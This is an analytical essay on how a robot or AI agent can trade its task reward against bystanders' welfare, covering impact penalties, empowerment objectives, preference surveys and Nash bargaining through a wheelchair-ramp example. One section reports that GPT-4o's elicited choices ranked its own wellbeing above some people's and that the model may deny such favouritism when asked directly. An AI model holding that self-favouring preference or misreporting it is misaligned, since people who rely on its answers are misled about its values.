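A delivery robot arrives at a building with one wheelchair ramp. If it parks on the ramp, its customer gets her parcel after 10 minutes instead of 15. A resident who uses a wheelchair is 2 minutes away from an appointment at a clinic inside, and the parked robot would delay her by 10 minutes.

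### Scoring each goal as achieved or not

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) rewards an agent for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other tasks. Each possible future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and it is worth 1 if the agent gets there and 0 if it doesn't. With a discount factor γ, a task that takes N steps is worth γ^N. The extra reward is the average of these values over all tasks, multiplied by a coefficient.

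Counting the future tasks that an action rules out gives a rough measure of its damage. A kitchen fire rules out far more tasks than a broken egg, but an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state would treat the two as equally bad. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple tasks to cover complicated ones too. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

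The original method would not count the harm on the ramp. As Alamdari and colleagues note, the extra reward depends on the agent's own ability to do later tasks, and the robot can drive off the ramp at any time. The designer instead has to calculate what the resident can reach.

Suppose the designer does this and also scores a completed delivery as 1, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. If the robot leaves the ramp free, the value of the delivery falls from 0.99¹⁰ to 0.99¹⁵, a loss of 0.044 for the customer. If it parks there, the value of the resident's appointment falls from 0.99² to 0.99¹², a loss of 0.094. Both losses are in the same unit, and the robot leaves the ramp free whenever the weight on the resident's loss is above 0.47.

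This calculation assumes that the robot knows where the resident is going. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat every state as equally likely to be the next goal. If she could be heading for any of 100 places, all two minutes away and 40 of them inside, her average loss is 0.037, and the robot parks unless the weight is above 1.18. Suppose the program also records whether the light is on in each indoor place, which she can change herself. Each indoor place then counts as two goals, so 80 of the 140 goals are indoors, and the threshold falls to 0.83. Describing the rooms in more detail would therefore make a robot with a weight of 1 leave the ramp free instead of parking.

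The method also treats all goals as equally important. If there is a noticeboard next to the clinic, reading it ten minutes late counts the same as reaching the clinic ten minutes late. If the appointment has a fixed time, the designer can define the goal as arriving by then, but a missed appointment still counts no more than any other missed goal. To make the clinic count for more, the designer has to give it a larger share of the average, which means setting an exchange rate between goals.

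To avoid rewarding interference, Krakovna and colleagues count only future tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. Otherwise an agent might take food from someone who is about to eat it, because a later task could involve the food. This rule also means the agent gets no credit for clearing a ramp that someone else has blocked.

Krakovna and colleagues set the coefficient to the highest value that still lets the agent complete its current task. As with relaxing an impact penalty until the agent acts, the result depends on how large a coefficient the task allows, not on how much other people could lose. The designer compares people's interests by choosing the goals and the share each one gets. Equal shares are a simple default, but nobody affected has agreed to them.

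### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot that has no task reward at all and tries to increase people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. The customer and the resident are then two people on the same footing. For each person h, the robot calculates

X = Σ V(g)^ζ

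where V(g) is the probability that she reaches goal g if she tries, and the sum runs over all her possible goals. They set ζ to 2, so that reliable options count for more. Being able to choose between two certain outcomes gives an X of 2, while four goals that she would reach half the time give an X of only 1. Her power is log₂ X, measured in bits.

When a parameter called ξ is 1, the value the paper uses, the robot's reward at any moment falls as the sum of 1/X over all people rises. X is smaller for a person with fewer options, so that person has more influence on the reward than someone with many. Suppose the resident can reach four goals, two of them inside the building, and the customer can reach eight, one of which she loses if her parcel comes late.

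| Person | X if the ramp is free | X if the robot parks | Change in −1/X from parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer | 7 | 8 | +0.018 |
| resident | 4 | 2 | −0.25 |
| resident, with each goal split into 20 | 80 | 40 | −0.0125 |

With the first list of the resident's goals, the robot favours leaving the ramp free. In the last row, the resident and her situation are the same, but the designer has divided each of her goals into 20 more specific ones. This makes her look more powerful, so her loss counts for less than the customer's gain and the robot favours parking. The length of her list of goals therefore affects the robot's choice, as the unit of her utility did before. Heitzig and Potham warn that using single end states as goals would cause problems when someone refines the model of the world.

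One of their design aims is comparability across people, which they achieve by assuming that a goal is an event that either happens or doesn't. The value of a goal is then a probability, which lies between 0 and 1 for everyone. They point out that this prevents utility monsters from dominating. But the same 50% chance may benefit one person more than another. The formula in effect applies the zero-one rule to each goal separately.

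Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the assumption of equal importance explicit. Their neutrality axiom requires that a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on what they are. Their anonymity axiom likewise requires that who a person is make no difference. They ignore what people actually want because goals change and are hard to infer, so a robot that acts on its best guess could be badly wrong, while one that keeps many options open doesn't need to guess.

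The parameter ξ determines how strongly the robot protects people who have few options. Suppose the resident can choose between going in and staying out only because of the ramp, so blocking it would take her from two options to one. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person who has two options can make up for her loss, but large enough gains to two such people can. With ξ at 3, even gains to seven such people are not enough, however large. Choosing ξ is therefore a moral decision, much like choosing the moral weight m.

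Heitzig and Potham also suggest that a robot could learn which goals people are likely to have and replace the sum with an average weighted by those probabilities. (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows that the original sum is equivalent to assuming all goals are equally likely.) But how often someone has a goal doesn't show how much it matters to her. If the resident reads the noticeboard every day and visits the clinic once a month, the noticeboard would get about thirty times as much weight as the clinic.

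In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a small grid world with a simulated person trapped behind a locked door. The person's goal could be any open cell, and the robot didn't know which. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging for the resident at the ramp, but the world had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test how the robot weighs one person's power against another's. The designer justifies that comparison with the axioms, which won't persuade anyone who thinks medical appointments matter more than noticeboards.

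### Putting the robot in the other person's place

A robot with a task reward already has one scale of its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use that scale for everyone. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the expected returns Q(s, a). Their version trains two networks. The first learns from the robot's own rewards as usual. The second chooses the robot's actions and learns to predict

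β · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a)) + (1 − β) · γ · max Q(s″, a)

Here r is the robot's reward, s′ is the next state, and s″ is that same state with the robot and the other party swapped. Both values of Q come from the first network, so the program scores the other party's situation by what it would be worth to the robot. β is the selfishness parameter. At β = 1 the robot ignores others, at 0.5 both sides count equally, and at 0.25 the other party counts three times as much as the robot.

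Both terms are in the robot's own points, so the caring weight is (1 − β)/β and needs no separate exchange rate.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because a selfish robot could remove the only danger in the room by harming the cat. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming it.

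In the other world, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. Each party's first battery was worth 1 point to it, its second 0.9, its third 0.8, and so on. One party taking all nine would get 5.4 points, while a split of five and four would give a total of 7.4. The rewards were most equal at a selfishness of 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

The projection worked in these tests because both parties had similar interests by design. The human valued batteries exactly as the robot did, and a collision was bad for both robot and cat. In the ramp example, the robot and the resident may have different interests. Suppose the robot can't climb steps and loses 1 point per minute. In the resident's place, it would lose 10 points by waiting, twice the 5 points it loses on the slower delivery, so at a selfishness of 0.5 it leaves the ramp free. But if the robot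 can climb steps, it would lose nothing from a blocked ramp, so it parks there unless its selfishness is 0.

In both cases the robot gives the missed appointment no weight, because it has no appointments of its own. The projection can also produce benefits that don't exist. If the robot still has its parcel when it takes the resident's place, it will rate her as better off the closer she is to the customer's door, even if she doesn't want to go there.

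Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that plugging into a wall may be good for a robot but not for a cat, and that two people can disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They suggest projecting only some kinds of reward, such as those for physical harm, and letting others signal when the robot has misjudged them. They also suggest combining the method with learning what others want. Harsanyi's thought experiment already includes that step, since he imagines having a friend's tastes as well as her circumstances, whereas the robot takes only the other's position.

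The designer writes a reward for deliveries, which the program then applies to people, and so compares the robot's task with their welfare without noticing. The golden rule, which inspired the method, supports applying the robot's reward to others only where they and the robot need the same things.

### Asking people about two anchor outcomes

A designer can instead ask the people involved. One approach uses two *anchor outcomes* that everyone can understand, such as an ordinary day and a day with three hours stranded far from home. The designer sets the difference in value between them to 1 for each person, then works out the value of every other outcome from that person's choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

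Suppose the customer is indifferent between waiting five extra minutes and taking a 1% risk of being stranded. The wait then counts as a loss of 0.01. The resident is indifferent between missing her appointment because of the blocked ramp and a 20% risk of being stranded, so she loses 0.2. If the robot's task reward falls by 1 point per minute, the exchange rate follows in three steps:

one task point = 0.01/5 = 0.002 anchor units

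resident's loss in task points = 0.2/0.002 = 100

moral weight above which the robot leaves the ramp free = 5/100 = 0.05

If the program records the resident's loss as 40 points of bystander value, each point is 0.2/40 = 0.005 anchor units, and k is 0.005/0.002 = 2.5.

The questions measure each person's losses relative to her own anchors. Treating three stranded hours as equally bad for both people makes their losses comparable, which is a convention of the kind List described. Like the ten-second wait, this convention gives less protection to anyone who suffers more from the reference harm, such as a resident who can't reach her medication while stranded. Errors in small probabilities also matter, because if the customer says 2% when 1% would be accurate, the resident's loss halves to 50 points.

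The anchors should therefore be familiar to both people. They should be bad enough to compare with the harm, but not so bad that the relevant risks become one in a million. Everyone can debate the choice of anchors before the robot goes into service, which gives the exchange rate some authority, provided that people like the resident have a say.

### Asking people which trade-offs are acceptable

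A simpler method is to ask a panel how long a customer should wait, at most, to spare a wheelchair user a ten-minute delay. Suppose five people answer 3, 5, 10, 20 and 60 minutes. Leaving the ramp free would delay the customer by five minutes, which four of the five consider worthwhile or an even trade, so the robot leaves it free.

Combining the answers into one rate is harder, because the result depends on how the designer averages them. The mean is 19.6 minutes per blockage. If the designer instead converts each answer into blockages per minute, averages those and converts back, the result is 7.1 minutes. If parking on the ramp would save 15 minutes, the robot would keep off it under the first average and park there under the second. The median (10 minutes) and the geometric mean (11.2 minutes) give the same rate whether the designer works in minutes per blockage or blockages per minute.

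The panel's answers also combine the exchange rate with the moral weight. Someone who says 3 minutes may think the delay hardly bothers a wheelchair user, or may know that it does bother them but think customers come first. To separate the two, the designer would have to ask panelists how bad each delay is for the person it affects before asking which one the robot should prevent.

Here the respondents compare one person's welfare with another's, and whoever selected them is responsible for whose judgement counts. A panel drawn from the robot's customers may include nobody who has ever needed a ramp. Even a representative sample of the public would contain few wheelchair users, and their answers could have no effect on the median.

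### Money as the common unit

The task side already involves money, because customers pay for deliveries. The designer could ask how much each person would pay to get her way. Suppose the customer would pay $4 to receive her parcel five minutes sooner, and the resident would pay $3 to keep the ramp clear. Measured in dollars, the robot should park on the ramp, because the customer would pay more than the resident.

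But people with more money can offer more for the same benefit. Suppose the customer earns ten times as much as the resident. If the benefit of money grows with the logarithm of income in the same way for both of them, an extra dollar matters ten times as much to the resident. Her $3 is then equivalent to $30 of the customer's money, and the robot should leave the ramp free. This correction assumes that people with equal incomes get equal satisfaction from them, which Robbins thought nobody could test. Using uncorrected dollars also compares people's welfare, since it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

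The answer also depends on whether the resident is asked what she would pay to keep the ramp clear or what she would accept to let the robot block it. She might accept no less than $60, because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. Asking what she would pay treats the ramp as something she has to buy, while asking what she would accept treats it as already hers. Choosing between the two questions therefore means deciding who has a right to the ramp, which can't be settled by surveying prices.

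A system might also ask a language model to estimate what the resident would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for one item and $4 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $8 to exchange the second for the first. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers. An exchange rate based on those answers would therefore depend on which question the system asked.

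### Exchange rates in language models' own choices

Robots and software agents increasingly use language models to make decisions, so an agent may have an implicit exchange rate even if nobody chose one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such rates by showing 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asking which "implied state of the world" each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, with random variation to allow for inconsistent answers. Larger models made choices that fitted a single utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples had circular preferences.

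To find exchange rates, they varied the quantities and fitted the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b

for N units of each good. In the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten lives in the United States. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of certain people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring any country if someone asks it directly.

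A common unit is easy to get here because one model makes all the choices, but the logarithm makes the resulting rates fragile. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 0.5 · ln N to sparing the customer N minutes of delay and 0.5 · ln N + 0.6 to sparing the resident N minutes at the ramp. The rate is exp(0.6/0.5), so one of the resident's minutes is worth 3.3 of the customer's. Her ten minutes are then worth 33 of the customer's, far more than the five at stake.

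If the random variation in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, this model spares the resident 73% of the time when each side has one minute at stake. If a different wording changed that share to 50%, the rate would fall to 1, and at 88% it would be 11. The robot leaves the ramp free at all three rates, but if parking saved the customer 20 minutes, it would park only at the rate of 1. The rate is also high when a model hardly responds to quantities. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same difference of 0.6 gives a rate of about 400.

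When a critic reran the experiments on lives with a reworded question, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The critic also found that GPT-4o mini chose $30 over saving lives under the original wording, but chose the lives more than 99.9% of the time under the new wording. The first author got a different result for the original question and said the dollar amounts served only as a reference scale to make the estimates more precise. Another reader thought it was a large leap from fitted curves to the claim that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten lives for one.

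Other work makes this criticism more plausible. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that the cultural values models express vary widely with how questions are formatted and phrased, and that small changes, such as negating a statement, make their answers less consistent. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) proposes stating exchange rates between groups as odds and measuring how far the context can shift them in each direction. That range would be more informative to a robot's designer than a single rate.

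We also don't know how well such choices predict what a model does when it has a job. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models produced no better work when it would lead to an outcome they had ranked high than to one they had ranked low. A robot's behaviour at the ramp therefore needs its own test, with the model controlling the robot.

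The comparisons in these models came out of training without anyone authorizing them, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the training text is a major cause. As a remedy, they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, but no actual citizens had agreed to the new exchange rates.

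## Rules that need no common unit

Most of the methods so far add a weighted measure of other people's welfare to the agent's task reward, which requires an exchange rate between the two. Multiplying them avoids this requirement. For example, someone looking for the rectangle with the largest area will choose the same one whether she measures widths in inches or centimetres, but if she looks for the largest width plus height, her choice can depend on the units.

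### Multiplying gains over a fallback

The product rule comes from bargaining theory. Each party has a *fallback*, the outcome it gets without an agreement, and its gain is how much better it does than that. The rule excludes any outcome that leaves a party below its fallback, and picks the one with the largest product of gains. Let V₁ and V₂ be the returns of the agent and a bystander, d₁ and d₂ their returns at the fallback, and m an exponent on the bystander's gain. The agent maximizes

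(V₁ − d₁) · (V₂ − d₂)^m

If someone changes the bystander's unit and zero, V₂ becomes cV₂ + b and d₂ becomes cd₂ + b. Then

(cV₂ + b) − (cd₂ + b) = c · (V₂ − d₂)

(V₁ − d₁) · [c · (V₂ − d₂)]^m = c^m · (V₁ − d₁) · (V₂ − d₂)^m

The factor c^m is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays best. The same argument works for the task reward.

The exponent replaces the caring weight and has no unit. For small changes, a 1% larger gain for the bystander counts as much as an m% larger gain for the agent.

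Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the rule with an exponent of 1. He gave two bargainers von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, set both to 0 for no cooperation, and left their units arbitrary. The bargainers could agree on gambles, so any mixture of two outcomes was available. Nash required the solution to meet three conditions. No available outcome may be better for both people. Removing options they wouldn't have chosen must not change the solution. If the possible gains are the same with the two people swapped, both must gain equally.

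His proof starts with units in which the outcome with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it with the first outcome would give a product above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, the first and third conditions would require a gain of 1 each. By the second condition, this remains the solution when only the real options are available.

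In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If all of Jack's utilities were 100 times larger, the product rule would recommend the same trade, while maximizing the sum would give Jack everything either of them owns.

### Craft World with a product

We can apply the rule to the three Craft World policies of Alamdari and colleagues. We set the fallback at −40 for the first agent and −123 for the second, which is what the second agent gets without the key.

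| What the first agent does | First agent's gain | Second agent's gain | Product | Product with second agent's rewards × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves with the key | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| returns the key | 15 | 90 | 1,350 | 135,000 |
| lets the other go first | 7 | 98 | 686 | 68,600 |

At an exponent of 1, the first agent returns the key. The last two policies tie where 15 · 90^m = 7 · 98^m, which gives

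m = ln(15/7) / ln(98/90) ≈ 8.9

Above this exponent, the first agent lets the other go first. Multiplying the second agent's rewards by 100 doesn't move the threshold, because 9,800/9,000 equals 98/90.

Leaving with the key has a product of 0 at any positive exponent, so any concern for the second agent rules it out. The rule excludes wrecking the factory because it puts the second agent below its fallback, so that option can't distort the exchange rate as it did under range normalization.

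If the agent can randomize and the rule applies to expected returns, the upper switch is gradual. Once the exponent reaches 6, the first agent sometimes lets the other go first, and from 14 it always does.

### From the unit to the zero

If the first agent's fallback rises from −40 to −34, its gains fall to 10, 9 and 1, and the last two policies tie where 9 · 90^m = 98^m, at an exponent of about 25.8. With an exponent of 10, the first agent lets the other go first under the old fallback but returns the key under the new one. Its choice changes although nobody's preferences or units do, because the rule depends on an arbitrary choice of zero instead of an arbitrary choice of unit.

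The product still implies an exchange rate. For small changes, one more point for the bystander is worth as much as

m · (V₁ − d₁) / (V₂ − d₂)

points of task reward. The ratio of the gains does the work of k, and the fallbacks determine that ratio. When the first agent returns the key, k is 15/90, or 0.17, with a fallback of −40 and 9/90, or 0.1, with a fallback of −34. Raising a party's fallback makes its gain smaller, so each further point for that party counts for more.

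Some fallbacks that look natural don't work. For example, suppose the first agent's fallback is −24, the score it could get if it cared about nobody. Returning the key would put it 1 point below that, so the rule only allows it to leave with the key. A designer who chooses −40 instead has already decided that the first agent may have to give up as much as 16 points.

Another candidate is a fair coin toss to decide whose favourite policy they follow. This gives average returns of −28.5 and −74. Of the three policies, only returning the key leaves both agents better off than the coin toss does. No outsider has to judge how much each may lose. But a party can weaken the other's position by having, or pretending to have, a very demanding favourite policy, such as the gardener's wish for the robot to weed her beds all day.

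### Doing nothing as the fallback

To prevent side effects, a designer would probably choose the no-op as the fallback. The delivery robot's parcel is worth 20 points minus one for each step. Compared with staying at the depot, crossing the flowers gains 14 points for the task and takes 10 from the gardener, so the rule excludes it. The detour gains 10 for the task and nothing for her, so the product of the gains is 0. Staying at the depot also has a product of 0, so the rule gives the robot no reason to deliver the parcel.

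If the gardener loses even 0.01 points to wheel noise, the detour also leaves her below her fallback, and the robot has to stay at the depot. Most useful tasks have the same problem, since they leave bystanders no better off and often annoy someone slightly.

Nash avoided the problem by considering only situations in which both people could gain and neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The robot and the gardener meet neither condition, because the gardener gains nothing from a stranger's parcel and the robot can trample her flowers without asking.

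Allowing negative gains makes things worse. If one bystander is harmed, the product becomes more negative the better the robot does its job, and if two are harmed, the product becomes positive. For example, if the robot crosses the flowers and also takes 3 points from a cyclist by blocking his path, the product is 14 · (−10) · (−3) = 420, so a robot that maximizes the product has a reason to harm both people.

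The robot could also make the product positive by doing the gardener a favour. If it picks up some litter on the detour, which takes 2 more steps and is worth 0.1 points to her, the gains are 8 for the robot and 0.1 for her. In effect, the robot exchanges a favour for permission to pass, and it would have to do the same for everyone else it might disturb.

### The worst harm a bystander may have to bear

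A designer can instead set the gardener's fallback at the worst harm she may have to bear. If that harm is a loss of D points, her gain over the fallback is D − 10 when the robot crosses her flowers and D when it goes around.

| Loss at the limit, D | Exponent above which the robot goes around |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.49 |
| 35 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.2 |

The limit rules out any harm greater than itself, whatever the exponent, and also determines how much smaller harms count. A loss of 10 points halves the gardener's gain if the limit is 20, but reduces it by only a tenth if the limit is 100.

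The designer should describe the limit as an outcome, such as a trampled bed and a broken fence, rather than as a number of points, so that rescaling the gardener's rewards doesn't change it. But people who mind that outcome more get less protection from smaller harms, as they did when a ten-second wait was the unit.

The result also depends on the task's fallback. If the fallback is non-delivery and the parcel is worth 200 points instead of 20, the task's gains are 194 and 190. With a limit of 20 for the gardener, the threshold falls from 0.49 to 0.03. The robot therefore takes the detour more readily when the parcel is more valuable, even though the detour takes just as long.

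Neither side can be trusted to set the limit alone. A manufacturer would want it low, since that permits worse harms and makes the lesser ones count for less. The gardener has no reason to accept a limit below the no-op, but a limit at the no-op would keep the robot at its depot. A city council that licenses delivery robots could set it, much as it decides how much noise residents have to tolerate. That would be a political decision about what the gardener is entitled to, and measuring her welfare more accurately wouldn't settle it.

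### Equal shares of the largest possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from another set of four axioms. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had, and a fraction has no unit either. In Craft World with the original fallback, the largest gains are 16 for the first agent and 98 for the second. Returning the key gives them 94% and 92% of those gains. To make the fractions equal, the first agent returns the key 97% of the time and lets the other go first the remaining 3%.

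The largest gains depend on which policies are listed, as in range normalization. Suppose the first agent could also run errands for the second, for returns of −39 and −20. The second agent's largest gain would then be 103, and its chance of going first would rise from 3% to 11%, even though the first agent would never run any errands. Returning the key would still maximize the Nash product.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) write in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, unlike Nash's, guarantees that new options never make one party worse off if they leave the other party's largest gain unchanged, as the errands do for the first agent.

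Agents that follow different rules can cooperate poorly. In one game, two agents get 4 and 1 points if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximizing the sum favours the first option, and helping the worse-off agent favours the second. The Nash product favours a coin toss between them, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. In experiments with this game and a more complex one, agents trained separately to maximize different measures of welfare cooperated much less well than agents trained on the same measure. Letting an agent switch between measures helped, but others could then exploit it by insisting on the measure they preferred. Two companies' robots could therefore interfere with each other even if each follows a defensible rule.

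### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

*Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the parties' returns, which ranks outcomes the same way as their product with every fallback set to 0. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximize it in two simulated worlds. In one, a taxi served several routes and earned a separate reward for each. No weighted sum of these rewards produced a policy that served every route. The best weighted sum had the highest total reward of all the methods but the lowest Nash welfare. The paper's own method had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward.

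In the other world, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. When all three were worth the same, the agent that maximized a weighted sum neglected swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the value of a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximized Nash welfare collected a balanced mix both times, so the invariance held in training as well as in theory.

Maximizing Nash welfare makes the learning problem harder, however. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy, if certain standard problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. The agent also has to remember what each party has already received, because someone who got little earlier should get priority later. In one of their examples with n parties, an agent with this memory achieves an average Nash welfare of 1, compared with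 at most 1/n without it.

They calculate welfare for each episode and then average the results, rather than averaging each person's returns first and calculating welfare from those averages. With the second method, a policy that gives everything to one of two people at random would look fair, even though one of them gets nothing in each episode.

All these rewards count things delivered or collected, so 0 is an obvious fallback and returns are never negative. Harm to bystanders has no such lower limit, and Fan and colleagues restrict their method to policies without negative returns. To handle returns of exactly 0, they add a small constant λ before taking logarithms, which makes the result depend on the rewards' units again. In Craft World, with λ and the exponent both set to 1, the first agent still returns the key. But if the second agent's rewards were 10,000 times smaller, returning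 the key would score 16 · 1.009 ≈ 16.1 and leaving with it would score 17 · 1 = 17, so the first agent would leave with it.

### Several people's feedback

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the product to train on people's comparisons. It begins with a case in which half the people value options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling everyone's comparisons makes the three options look equally good. Learning a separate reward for each group and multiplying the rewards selects the compromise, B, because its product is ¼ and the others' are 0.

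In a simulation with 24 parties in three groups with different preferences, a system that learned separate rewards and then maximized Nash welfare came closer to the best possible policy than a system that fitted one reward to everyone's comparisons. This held for every amount of data tested, and more data didn't close the gap. The separate rewards also led to better results for the average party and for the worst-off one.

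But comparisons between options don't reveal a fallback. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to every reward to keep all the values positive. It cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of feedback can show which constant is right, and they point out that different constants may favour different policies. For example, if option X is worth 5 and 1 to two people and option Y is worth 2 and 3, Y has the larger product, by 6 to 5. After adding 10 to each value, X wins by 165 to 156. In general,

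(x + C) · (y + C) = C² + C · (x + y) + xy

so with a large constant C the choice depends almost entirely on the sum x + y, and the units matter again unless the designer rescales the constant with them.

### Blindness to what is at stake

A rule that ignores changes of unit also ignores real differences in how much people have at stake. Suppose the robot must either cross the gardener's flowers, in which case she loses 10 points out of a limit of 20, or block the cyclist's path, in which case he loses 3 out of a limit of 6. Crossing the flowers leaves gains of 10 for her and 6 for him, and blocking the path leaves gains of 20 and 3, so the product is 60 either way. If the designer then learned that one of the gardener's points matters a thousand times as much as one of the cyclist's, adjusting for this would multiply both products by a thousand, just as a change of unit would, and the two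 options would still tie.

For a single person, a fixed limit distinguishes large harms from small ones. If a pedestrian's limit is a bruised knee, a loss of 5 points, the robot may splash her shoes to save 4 steps but may not push her in front of a bus. The distinction disappears if the designer sets the limit separately for each decision, for example at twice the harm in question. A splash and a death then both halve her gain, so they count the same, as they did when the robot rescaled for each decision.

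Ignoring stakes can also be an advantage, because no one can control the decision by claiming enormous ones. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat a person who is unsure which moral theory is right as if the theories were bargaining inside her. They found that bargaining is somewhat less likely to let a theory she hardly believes dictate her choice because its stakes are huge, but they still tentatively preferred to weight each theory's values by its probability and add them up. Their 2024 version uses a form of Nash's solution. In it, they compare bargaining with a sum whose exchange rates come from the structure of each theory, and they leave open which is better.
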